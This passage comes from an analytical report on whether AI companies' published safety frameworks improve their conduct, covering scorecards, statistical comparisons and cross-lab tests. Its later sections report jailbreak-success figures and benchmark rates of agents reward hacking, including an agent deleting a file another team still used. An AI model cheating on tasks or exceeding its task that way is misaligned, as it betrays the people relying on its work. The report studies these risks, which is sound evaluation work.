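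His later accounts are more personal. According to The Decoder, he said he left because he no longer trusted the leaders' sincerity. He had led the GPT-3 project, but others at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, which Business Today (2026) quotes, he asked why anyone would argue with people they don't trust and whose vision they don't share.

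Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former employees of both companies and found more ordinary motives as well. In their account, which To Vima republished, Amodei fought to keep OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, off the language-model project, and was angry to learn that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were meeting Barack Obama without him. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. He left around the end of 2020 with his sister and nearly a dozen others. In a parting memo he distinguished "market" companies from "public good" companies, and said the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

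These accounts are compatible, since people can leave over safety and also because they can't stand a colleague. But the mix of motives matters for explaining why Anthropic had a framework early. If everyone had left over safety, the split would have sorted OpenAI's staff by caution, and Anthropic's early framework would be a result of that sorting. If they had left in a quarrel about power and credit, the split would have sorted them by caution less neatly.

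Hagey and Jin also report that in 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, shared a house in San Francisco with both Amodeis. He was engaged to Daniela, whom he later married, and all three were committed to AI safety. The same small circle of friends and relatives therefore contributed to Anthropic's founding and, years later, to its policy. Their shared concern about AI could explain much of Anthropic's caution even if the policy added nothing.

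### Measuring culture, talent and risk appetite

To adjust for prior caution, a researcher would need figures from before 2023 for many labs. Most available measures are too recent or measure something other than caution.

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on governance and accountability, which bear on culture. The grade covers legal structure and mandate, whistleblowing policies, and the company's record on letting staff raise concerns. Among the five companies with frameworks, Anthropic received a B in July 2026, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Among the four without one, Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The companies with frameworks average 1.6 and the others about 0.2 on the institute's numerical scale, where a B is 3 and an F is 0.

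We would expect that gap whether healthier companies adopt frameworks or frameworks make companies healthier. Anthropic's framework was nearly three years old by July 2026, so it could have affected the company by then. The grades also partly reflect openness, because the reviewers relied on public documents and on a survey that only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. A secretive company with a healthy culture would probably have scored badly.

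Legal structure is easier to date, but it is a weak guide to how a lab behaves. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit still controlled it when Amodei classed it as a market company in his memo.

Staff retention is a possible measure of talent, and some of the figures are early enough to be useful. In 2017 OpenAI lost between 10 and 20 per cent of its 60 staff. According to Hagey and Jin, they were dismissed after Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked for a list of what each employee had contributed. One of them later co-founded Anthropic. The departures of 2020 were voluntary and at least partly about safety. A table of retention rates would count both groups as lost staff, although only the later departures offer much evidence about attitudes to risk.

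The number of people working on safety would be a more direct measure. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, even though the company has a published framework.

Leaders' statements about catastrophe are a common proxy for risk appetite. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement predates their frameworks but doesn't distinguish the three companies. The Future of Life Institute finds that Mistral's leaders, by contrast, consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. That fits Mistral's lack of a framework, though the assessment dates from 2026.

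Numerical estimates can also come too late to show how the labs differed before they had frameworks. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Such estimates also don't measure appetite for risk, because someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent and builds the technology anyway may have a larger appetite for risk than someone who builds it believing it to be harmless.

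The length of a release delay is probably a better measure, because a company gives something up by waiting. Before they had frameworks, OpenAI took about nine months to release GPT-2 in full and spent seven months preparing GPT-4, and Anthropic held Claude back for most of a year. But three delays at two companies are far too few for a statistical adjustment, and their length depends on when one considers a model finished.

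### Two resignations in 2026

Two resignations in autumn 2026 may be evidence about the labs' cultures. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to the news site Digital Market Reports.

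Neither resignation can show what these companies were like before they had frameworks, because by then Anthropic's was three years old and OpenAI's almost as old. Robinson may have been describing a culture that the framework had failed to improve, or one that would have been even worse without it.

A framework might also make this kind of resignation more likely. It may attract people who take catastrophe seriously, and it gives them a written standard to judge their employer by. Only companies with safety staff can have them resign in protest, so a researcher who adjusted for resignations as a sign of prior carelessness could penalise the companies that had hired worried people.

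### What a pledge reveals about a lab

A framework can tell outsiders that a lab is careful even if it does nothing to make the lab careful. This is the idea of a costly signal, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It distinguishes four kinds:

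- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as when a developer invests in testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

A published framework mainly ties a company's hands. CSET counts Anthropic's delay of Claude as an instalment cost, because the company gave up future revenue. (One of CSET's authors, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time.)

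A signal reveals what kind of lab is sending it only if it costs a careless lab more than a careful one. Suppose that a framework brings a lab $10 million in goodwill, that following it costs $30 million in tests and safeguards, and that breaking it would cost even more. A careful lab would have spent $28 million on those precautions anyway, so the framework costs it only $2 million extra, and it publishes one. A careless lab would have spent nothing, so it would be paying the full $30 million for $10 million in goodwill, and it doesn't publish one. Customers can now tell the labs apart, but the framework has increased spending on precautions by only $2 million.

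Now suppose governments and large customers start to insist on frameworks, making one worth $40 million. The careless lab publishes one too and spends $30 million on precautions it would otherwise have skipped. Having a framework no longer shows which lab is careful, but it has greatly changed how the careless one behaves. If nobody checks whether labs comply, however, the careless lab can publish its framework and spend nothing on precautions, so the framework doesn't show which lab is careful or change what the careless one does.

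A framework can show a lot about a lab while having little effect on it, and the reverse is also possible. Information about the lab may be enough for a customer who wants a careful supplier, but not for a government deciding whether to make frameworks compulsory.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of good intent can't work as signals by themselves, because honest and dishonest companies can make the same ones. Signals work better when they are hard to fake. A gazelle has to be agile to leap high in front of a predator, but a harmless frog can have the bright colours of a poisonous one. Rosenstock also warns that a signal loses its meaning once people reward it for its own sake. On that reasoning, Anthropic's 2023 framework is better evidence of caution than the frameworks that companies published in 2025 to meet the Seoul deadline.

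The early pledges are also less informative if companies could drop them with few consequences, because a careless company could then have made the same promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers objected strongly, but Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, still the highest of the nine companies. Wildeford argues more generally in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies can withdraw from such pledges with few immediate consequences unless governments and the public keep watching.

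### Caution under pressure

Even if the adopters were careful before they had frameworks, they might not have stayed careful. Wildeford describes competition between labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off moving carefully but each company gains by cutting corners while its rivals don't. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei has admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits.

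A framework might work by preserving caution that a lab would otherwise have lost. Suppose a cautious lab has 4 incidents a year before it adopts a framework and still has 4 a year afterwards. If competition would have pushed the number to 6 without the framework, the framework prevents 2 incidents a year, even though the lab's record didn't change.

But companies can also abandon written pledges. Wildeford recalls that Google promised in 2018, after protests by its employees, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and world politics. The pledge may have restrained Google for some of those seven years, but Google gave it up under the kind of pressure it would have been most useful against.

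OpenAI offers the best recent example of a framework that may have changed what a lab did. In August 2026, the company slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this a role reversal because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. Having a written threshold may have given more influence to people at OpenAI who wanted to wait.

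OpenAI might have delayed Astra even without the framework, as it had delayed GPT-2 and GPT-4. Altman was saying at the time that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", which is a reason for delay whether or not a policy covers it. OpenAI was also already rewriting the framework, so it could perhaps have changed the threshold instead of slowing the release. Before crediting the framework with the delay, one would want to know who at OpenAI had wanted to release Astra on schedule and whether the threshold stopped them.

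## Scorecards of documents and practices

A scorecard grades several companies against one list of criteria, so it covers far more companies than the history of a single decision, such as OpenAI's delay of Astra. In the most recent large scorecard, companies with frameworks score much higher than companies without them. But the graders gave marks for having a framework, and the two groups differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show that frameworks made anyone safer.

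### Marks for the text of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers came from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. The team adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, decides what level of risk is acceptable, reduces risk, and assigns responsibility for all this.

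Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for chemical and biological risks. A framework gets 0 per cent if it never mentions the subject and 100 per cent if it meets the highest possible standard, with five steps in between. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

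Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 per cent if it copied the best passage on every criterion from among the twelve companies.

These marks are very low partly because the team deliberately chose an aspirational standard. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent doesn't mean that it does a third of what is necessary. The score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

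One researcher initially scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The study gives no agreement rate, and this procedure couldn't easily have produced one, because a single person made each initial judgement. Instead, the team published more than 100,000 words of quotations and reasons. A reader can use these to check any of the 780 individual scores, but can't tell how far a second team's totals would have differed. This uncertainty matters for close totals such as those of Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one percentage point apart.

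The bigger limitation is that the scores don't reflect whether companies follow their frameworks. The scorers give xAI as an example of how misleading this can be. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. xAI had also put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and left them out of the final version that August. Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above the thresholds in the draft. None of this affected xAI's score of 16 per cent, the same as NVIDIA's.

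A score can also be too low when a company does more than it writes down. And a company can earn marks just for having a rule, even a bad one, such as a threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever cross it.

The study wasn't designed to measure the effect of having a framework, and it can't, because it has no comparison group of companies without one and its scores describe texts. Stelling and colleagues suggest that raising the typical framework's score to 51 per cent could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks reduce risk, which is what a defender of frameworks needs to establish.

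### Marks for what companies disclosed

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded companies' publicly disclosed conduct instead of their policy texts. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and applied them to the sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described. The evidence ran to the end of 2024.

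The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 and Apple lowest with 13. Some points were easy to get. Eight companies received full marks for audio and image watermarking although they made no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

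Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 per cent. Two people who each awarded points at random to 53 per cent of the company-indicator pairs would agree about half the time, so the observed rate is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team discussed and settled the other 117 cases, about seven indicators per company. That is more than enough to change the order of companies with similar scores, since OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic. It is less likely to explain large gaps between groups of companies, unless the scorers consistently favoured one group.

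The seven companies that signed the pledge in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. The early signatories' two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the pledge better, which would make the gap a selection effect.

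Their search for evidence also makes this hard to rule out. The automated part looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing.

The other gap is between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its six members averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7. All six members were also early signatories, and the only other early signatory was Inflection AI, which scored 37 per cent, lower than the average for the companies that signed in September. So the data can't be used to separate the effect of signing early from the effect of belonging to the Forum, though Inflection's score, the only one that might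 help, suggests that signing early made little difference.

Membership may not have made much difference either. The Forum's members are large companies that build frontier models, and the White House wrote its pledge with such models in mind. Wang and colleagues say that parts of the pledge, such as those about protecting model weights, make little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

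One of the 30 indicators is also partly circular. It measures whether a company takes part in a forum that shares information about risks, and the scorers awarded it largely for membership of the Frontier Model Forum. All six members got the point, and only one other company did. Removing that indicator would narrow the gap only slightly, from about 34 points to 32, with members averaging 73.6 per cent and the others 41.7.

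The study's main limitation for judging the effect of a pledge is that it includes no company that didn't sign. Even if every signatory had scored 100 per cent, we wouldn't know whether the pledge had changed anything. Wang and colleagues recognise this and recommend that companies publish reports after making commitments, partly to clarify whether they did anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. A company's own account of what it would have done without the pledge would be weak evidence, but the White House didn't ask companies for one.

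### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 includes companies without frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven outside experts, who each gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

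The experts could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked. This lets a specialist discount an indicator that doesn't mean much, but two experts can also reach the same grade for different reasons. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how well the panel agreed. It does report some disagreement on governance. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

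That disagreement reflects a problem with the whole index, since the institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. Openness therefore improves a company's grade in the index, although it can make the company's incident record look worse.

### Where the rankings conflict

The table compares the companies that at least two of these studies graded. The first column of scores covers frameworks from 2025 or earlier, the second covers practices disclosed by the end of 2024, and the third draws on evidence up to June 2026.

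| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework text | Wang and colleagues: disclosed practices | Future of Life Institute: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (as Google) | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | not graded | 0.65 |
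| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | not graded |

All three put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top but disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because in its framework Meta describes concrete scenarios for how a catastrophe could happen and promises more monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind leaves more to its own discretion. Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch, which graded companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other assessments count things such as safety research and model cards, which theirs left out.

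That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's panel also gave Google DeepMind a higher grade than Meta, a C against a C−, in the domain that covers only safety frameworks. For that domain, the institute used SaferAI's own list of indicators and drew on its evidence. Both companies revised their frameworks in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a researcher testing whether companies with better frameworks have fewer incidents would first have to decide which of these two companies has the better framework, and the experts disagree.

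An earlier scorecard suggests that Google DeepMind's lead in practice does not come from its framework. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* gave Google DeepMind 75 per cent and Meta 48 per cent when neither had published a framework. Google DeepMind lost marks mainly because it was still preparing one, but it already had some careful practices. For instance, a team that wanted to use data to train a frontier model had to submit a request to a dedicated data team.

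The table contains a similar hint that careful companies write fuller frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere published their frameworks only in 2025, after Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence, so these frameworks can't have produced the companies' 2024 practices. The first three had scored between 67 and 73 per cent on disclosed practices, and their frameworks later scored between 18 and 21. Cohere had scored 43 per cent on practices, and its framework later scored 8. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and company size could explain this one.

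G42 came third in SaferAI's ranking. Its framework scored 24 per cent overall and 38 per cent on governance, where only Anthropic did better. SaferAI had helped write the framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. The score may well be fair, since METR also found all nine of its features in G42's document. But a company that takes advice from SaferAI will naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria, and there is no independent grade of G42's practices for comparison, because neither Wang and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute graded the company. The case also shows that a company can raise its score by getting help with the drafting, even if its engineers do nothing differently.

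Even when scorecards agree, their findings aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's index drew on SaferAI, and also took its record of companies' safety research largely from AI Lab Watch. If either source made a mistake about a company, the index could have repeated it.

### Five companies with frameworks against four without

The 2026 index covers both kinds of company, so we can compare them directly. The institute did not make this comparison, and we did the calculations below using the published scores.

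The five companies with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have an average overall score of 1.78. The four without frameworks (Z.ai at 0.88, Alibaba Cloud at 0.87, DeepSeek at 0.47 and Mistral at 0.33) average 0.64. The gap is 1.15 points, more than a full letter grade.

With only nine companies, one might wonder whether this is luck. A permutation test gives an answer. Suppose that the label "has a framework" is meaningless, like a sticker that someone put on five companies at random. There are 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine, and we can calculate the gap for each one. Only 3 of the 126 give a gap as large as the real one. They are the real labelling and two others, in which xAI swaps places with Z.ai or with Alibaba Cloud. So a random labelling would produce such a gap 2.4 per cent of the time. (Another three labellings produce an equally large gap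 in the other direction, which makes it 4.8 per cent if we count both.)

Many researchers would call that statistically significant. But frameworks were not assigned at random, so the test cannot show why the companies that have them score higher. All five companies with frameworks are American-owned, while the other four are Chinese or French. Grouping the companies by American ownership would therefore give the same gap of 1.15 and the same result of 3 in 126. The test supports the claim that American ownership makes AI companies safer just as strongly as the claim that frameworks do. The same is true of any other trait that these five companies share and the other four lack.

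The Future of Life Institute explains that Chinese companies must already file their algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments before release and label AI-generated content. It suggests that this is partly why they make so few voluntary promises. A Chinese company without a safety framework therefore doesn't show what an American company would do without one.

A larger sample would not help either. With a thousand of the invented labs, almost no random labelling would match the gap that prior caution produces by itself, so the probability would be close to zero even if frameworks did nothing. A small probability rules out chance as an explanation, but it does not rule out selection.

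### Counting frameworks twice

The comparison is also circular because the index partly measures whether a company has a framework. A company gets points for having one, even if the framework has no other effect.

The safety frameworks domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade. The Future of Life Institute reports that the four companies without a framework earned marks in that domain only for things such as signing relevant commitments or having a dedicated safety team. The information sharing domain has indicators for signing the Seoul commitments and the European code of practice, and for answering the institute's own survey. Four of the five companies with frameworks answered the survey, but only one of the four without frameworks did.

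The survey can also affect what the graders believe about a company. In a grading sheet for the previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that, according to xAI's own survey response, the company had substantially implemented its framework. Some months earlier, xAI had released Grok 4 without the promised model card.

To see how much these features matter, we can convert the letter grades in each domain to points and average them for the two groups.

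| Domain | Five companies with frameworks | Four companies without |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.35 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.03 |

Most of the gap remains without the two domains that explicitly reward frameworks and commitments. It averages about 1.2 points across all six domains in the table and about 1.1 across the other four. The largest gap is in risk assessment, which is meant to cover tests that companies have carried out. Frameworks might have their effect there, since following one involves running such tests.

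But the risk assessment grades also depend heavily on disclosure. All four companies without frameworks received an F because, according to the institute, they offered little or nothing to assess. They may not test their models for dangerous abilities, or they may do some testing and not publish the results. In the second case, the same secrecy would explain both the bad grade and the lack of a published framework.

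The current harms domain depends least on a company's paperwork. The institute describes it as covering demonstrated outcomes instead of commitments. Its nine indicators include four sets of safety benchmarks (standard tests given to each company's main model), how well a company's safeguards survive when users retrain the model, and how the company has responded to serious incidents. Here the companies with frameworks average 1.48 and the others 1.03. About one in four of the possible labellings (31 of 126) produce a gap at least this large, so chance alone could easily explain it.

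Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, both received a C−, while Meta and xAI, which do have frameworks, received a D− and an F. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above a C−.

These figures are approximate because each letter grade covers a range of scores. The institute appears to round down, since Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 received a C+, though it was close to a B−, and xAI's 0.65 received an F. An F in a domain might therefore mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7, and the exact scores could give a somewhat different count from 31.

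The comparison also doesn't show that frameworks fail to work. Nine companies are too few to reveal a modest effect. Frameworks are also mostly about catastrophes, while the current harms domain includes user privacy, watermarks and military contracts. A framework could make it much harder to get help with a biological weapon and have no effect on any of those. The disclosure problem also affects this domain to some extent, since the reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. Giving every company's model the same test for dangerous requests would be a fairer comparison.

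### Whether Mistral belongs in the group without frameworks

With so few companies, the result can depend on how we classify one of them. The doubtful case is Mistral, which had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul when the institute gathered its evidence. In October 2026, Mistral announced its largest model, Mistral Large 4, and said that cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities were testing the model for weaknesses before the company released the weights. Its description of this testing does not mention a framework.

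But Mistral may have a framework that the public hasn't seen. It signed the European Union's code of practice, which, as Stelling and colleagues explain, requires signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study for the European Commission, explains that the framework must set out, among other things, who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly.

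A secret framework can't expose a company to pressure from journalists or customers, but it could still guide the company's staff, and officials could hold the company to it. If Mistral has one and we move the company to the group with frameworks, the six companies in that group average 1.54 and the remaining three average 0.74. A gap at least that large occurs in 10 of the 84 possible labellings, or about 12 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent before the move. So whether the finding is statistically significant depends on whether Mistral has a secret framework.

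### What scorecards are good for

Scorecards are a good way to find out what companies have promised, what they have left out and whether this is changing, though a poor way to find out what effects the frameworks have.

One use of a scorecard is to answer a company that calls a demand unrealistic. If another company has already agreed to the demand, it is at least possible to commit to it in writing. Stelling and colleagues found that companies could improve most by copying one another in governance, where the median framework scored 20 per cent and a combination of the best existing passages would score 75 per cent. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Other companies could copy these arrangements without any scientific breakthrough. On deciding what level of risk is acceptable,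 the best existing passages together would score only 28 per cent, and no company has a solution that others could copy.

Companies often have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and Wang and colleagues found that the sixteen signatories scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging below 25 per cent. Yet at least one company had published enough to earn the point on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

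The 51 per cent shows that each promise was acceptable to at least one company, but not that a single company could keep them all. Building a safeguard also takes more resources than promising one.

Scorecards are also useful for finding gaps that every company shares, which a comparison between companies would miss. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks commits its company to a process for discovering kinds of risk nobody has thought of yet. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its main model. Such a trial is a controlled experiment and the closest practical substitute for the ideal test of how much a model helps people with weapons. The institute's panel also found that almost no company gets a fully independent review of its safety tests. None of the five companies with frameworks had run the trial,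 so a framework is presumably not enough to make a company do these things.

A scorecard that uses the same criteria each time can track change. In the winter 2025 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute marked Anthropic down for leaving a human uplift trial out of the company's latest round of risk assessment. By the next edition, Meta's overall grade had risen from D to D+, while OpenAI's had fallen from C+ to C, Z.ai's from D to D−, and xAI's and DeepSeek's from D to F.

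Among companies with frameworks, one grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Among the three companies without frameworks that appear in both editions, two grades fell and one stayed the same. This comparison shows little, because the institute had added two indicators to the current harms domain and one new member to the panel, and for the first time xAI had not returned the survey. Some of the fall in xAI's grade may reflect the missing answers rather than worse behaviour.

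A series of scores that began before the first framework would have been more useful. The Leverhulme Centre's early scores for Google DeepMind and Meta come closest, but the centre used different criteria from the later scorecards, so we can't compare the two sets of scores to measure change. If someone had graded the same companies on the same practices every year from 2022, without giving marks for the framework itself, we could at least see whether a company improved faster after it adopted one.

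## Tests of different labs' models under the same conditions

A shared test gives several companies' models the same requests and marks the answers in the same way. Companies don't grade themselves, and a secretive company can't do badly just because it publishes little, since a tester needs only paid access to its model. Everyone also gets the same yardstick. Labs more often compare a new model with its own predecessor. As FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out, that shows whether the model has improved but not how it compares with a rival. (FAR.AI is a non-profit that tests AI safeguards.)

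Giving models the same test does not remove selection bias, because the models still come from companies that differ in staff, money, customers and caution. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, class any comparison of existing public models as an observational study, however good the measurements are. They single out calendar time as a confounder. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once, so anything that spread over the same years can look like the cause of an improvement. Safety frameworks spread between 2023 and 2025, when companies were also learning to build better filters.

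In the best-known early attempt, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer filters relaxed, and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved at least as well as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Neither company graded itself, but each had developed its tests around its own models. Both companies had safety frameworks, so the exchange couldn't show what difference having one makes.

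### Four companies with frameworks

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tried the same jailbreaks on the leading models of four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, explosives, cyber, and radiological and nuclear. They generated 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

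| Model | Company | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs are what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably spend on random attacks before one worked. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the figure is a statistical minimum. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood them, so the result doesn't depend on one good release. The test conditions differed slightly, in a way that strengthens the finding. Timm and colleagues first screened Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning setting, at which models are generally easier to break, and ran Gemini and Grok at their highest.

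The cost differs by a factor of more than 240 between Anthropic and xAI, but all four companies have published frameworks, so having one can't explain the spread. In a 2025 test of weapons-related requests, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 96 per cent of the time against Mistral Small. Anthropic had a framework and Mistral had not published one. The 48-fold gap doesn't rule out prior caution as the explanation, because these models are the two ends of a long list and FAR.AI's results show that very large gaps also occur among companies with frameworks.

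The quality of a company's framework might explain more than whether it has one. The four companies rank in the same order on Stelling and colleagues' marks for their frameworks as they do in FAR.AI's results, if we treat the top two as tied. A random ordering of four companies would match that well one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that companies with stricter frameworks have stronger safeguards. A company's prior caution could also explain both.

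The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, attributes differences between systems mostly to how much effort and money the company has put into defences, and to which models it chose to protect most strongly. A safety framework could be the reason for the effort, but AISI doesn't examine that.

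Using results from a public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). This helps rule out the alternative explanation that more capable models are simply harder to trick, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably didn't get strong safeguards just by building capable models.

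AISI also measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. One leading system took 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. AISI doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't match these results to companies or frameworks. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so the zeros in FAR.AI's table don't show that a system can't be jailbroken. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks and left out the more resource-intensive kinds that adapt to their target.

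### When one company's models disagree

A company has one framework but many models, and the models can differ greatly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, covers both misuse and the behaviour of models working as agents. In its misuse tests, the score is the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In its test of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task instead of doing it properly, the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated. These are three models that the firm added in November:

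| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Both OpenAI models did better than Gemini 4 Neon on all three tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

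But Google DeepMind's other models cheated far more often than Neon did. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The gap between Neon and Flash is almost 55 percentage points, compared with about 7 between Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. A researcher who chose Flash to represent Google DeepMind would judge the company much more harshly than one who chose Neon, even though the company wrote the framework for both models.

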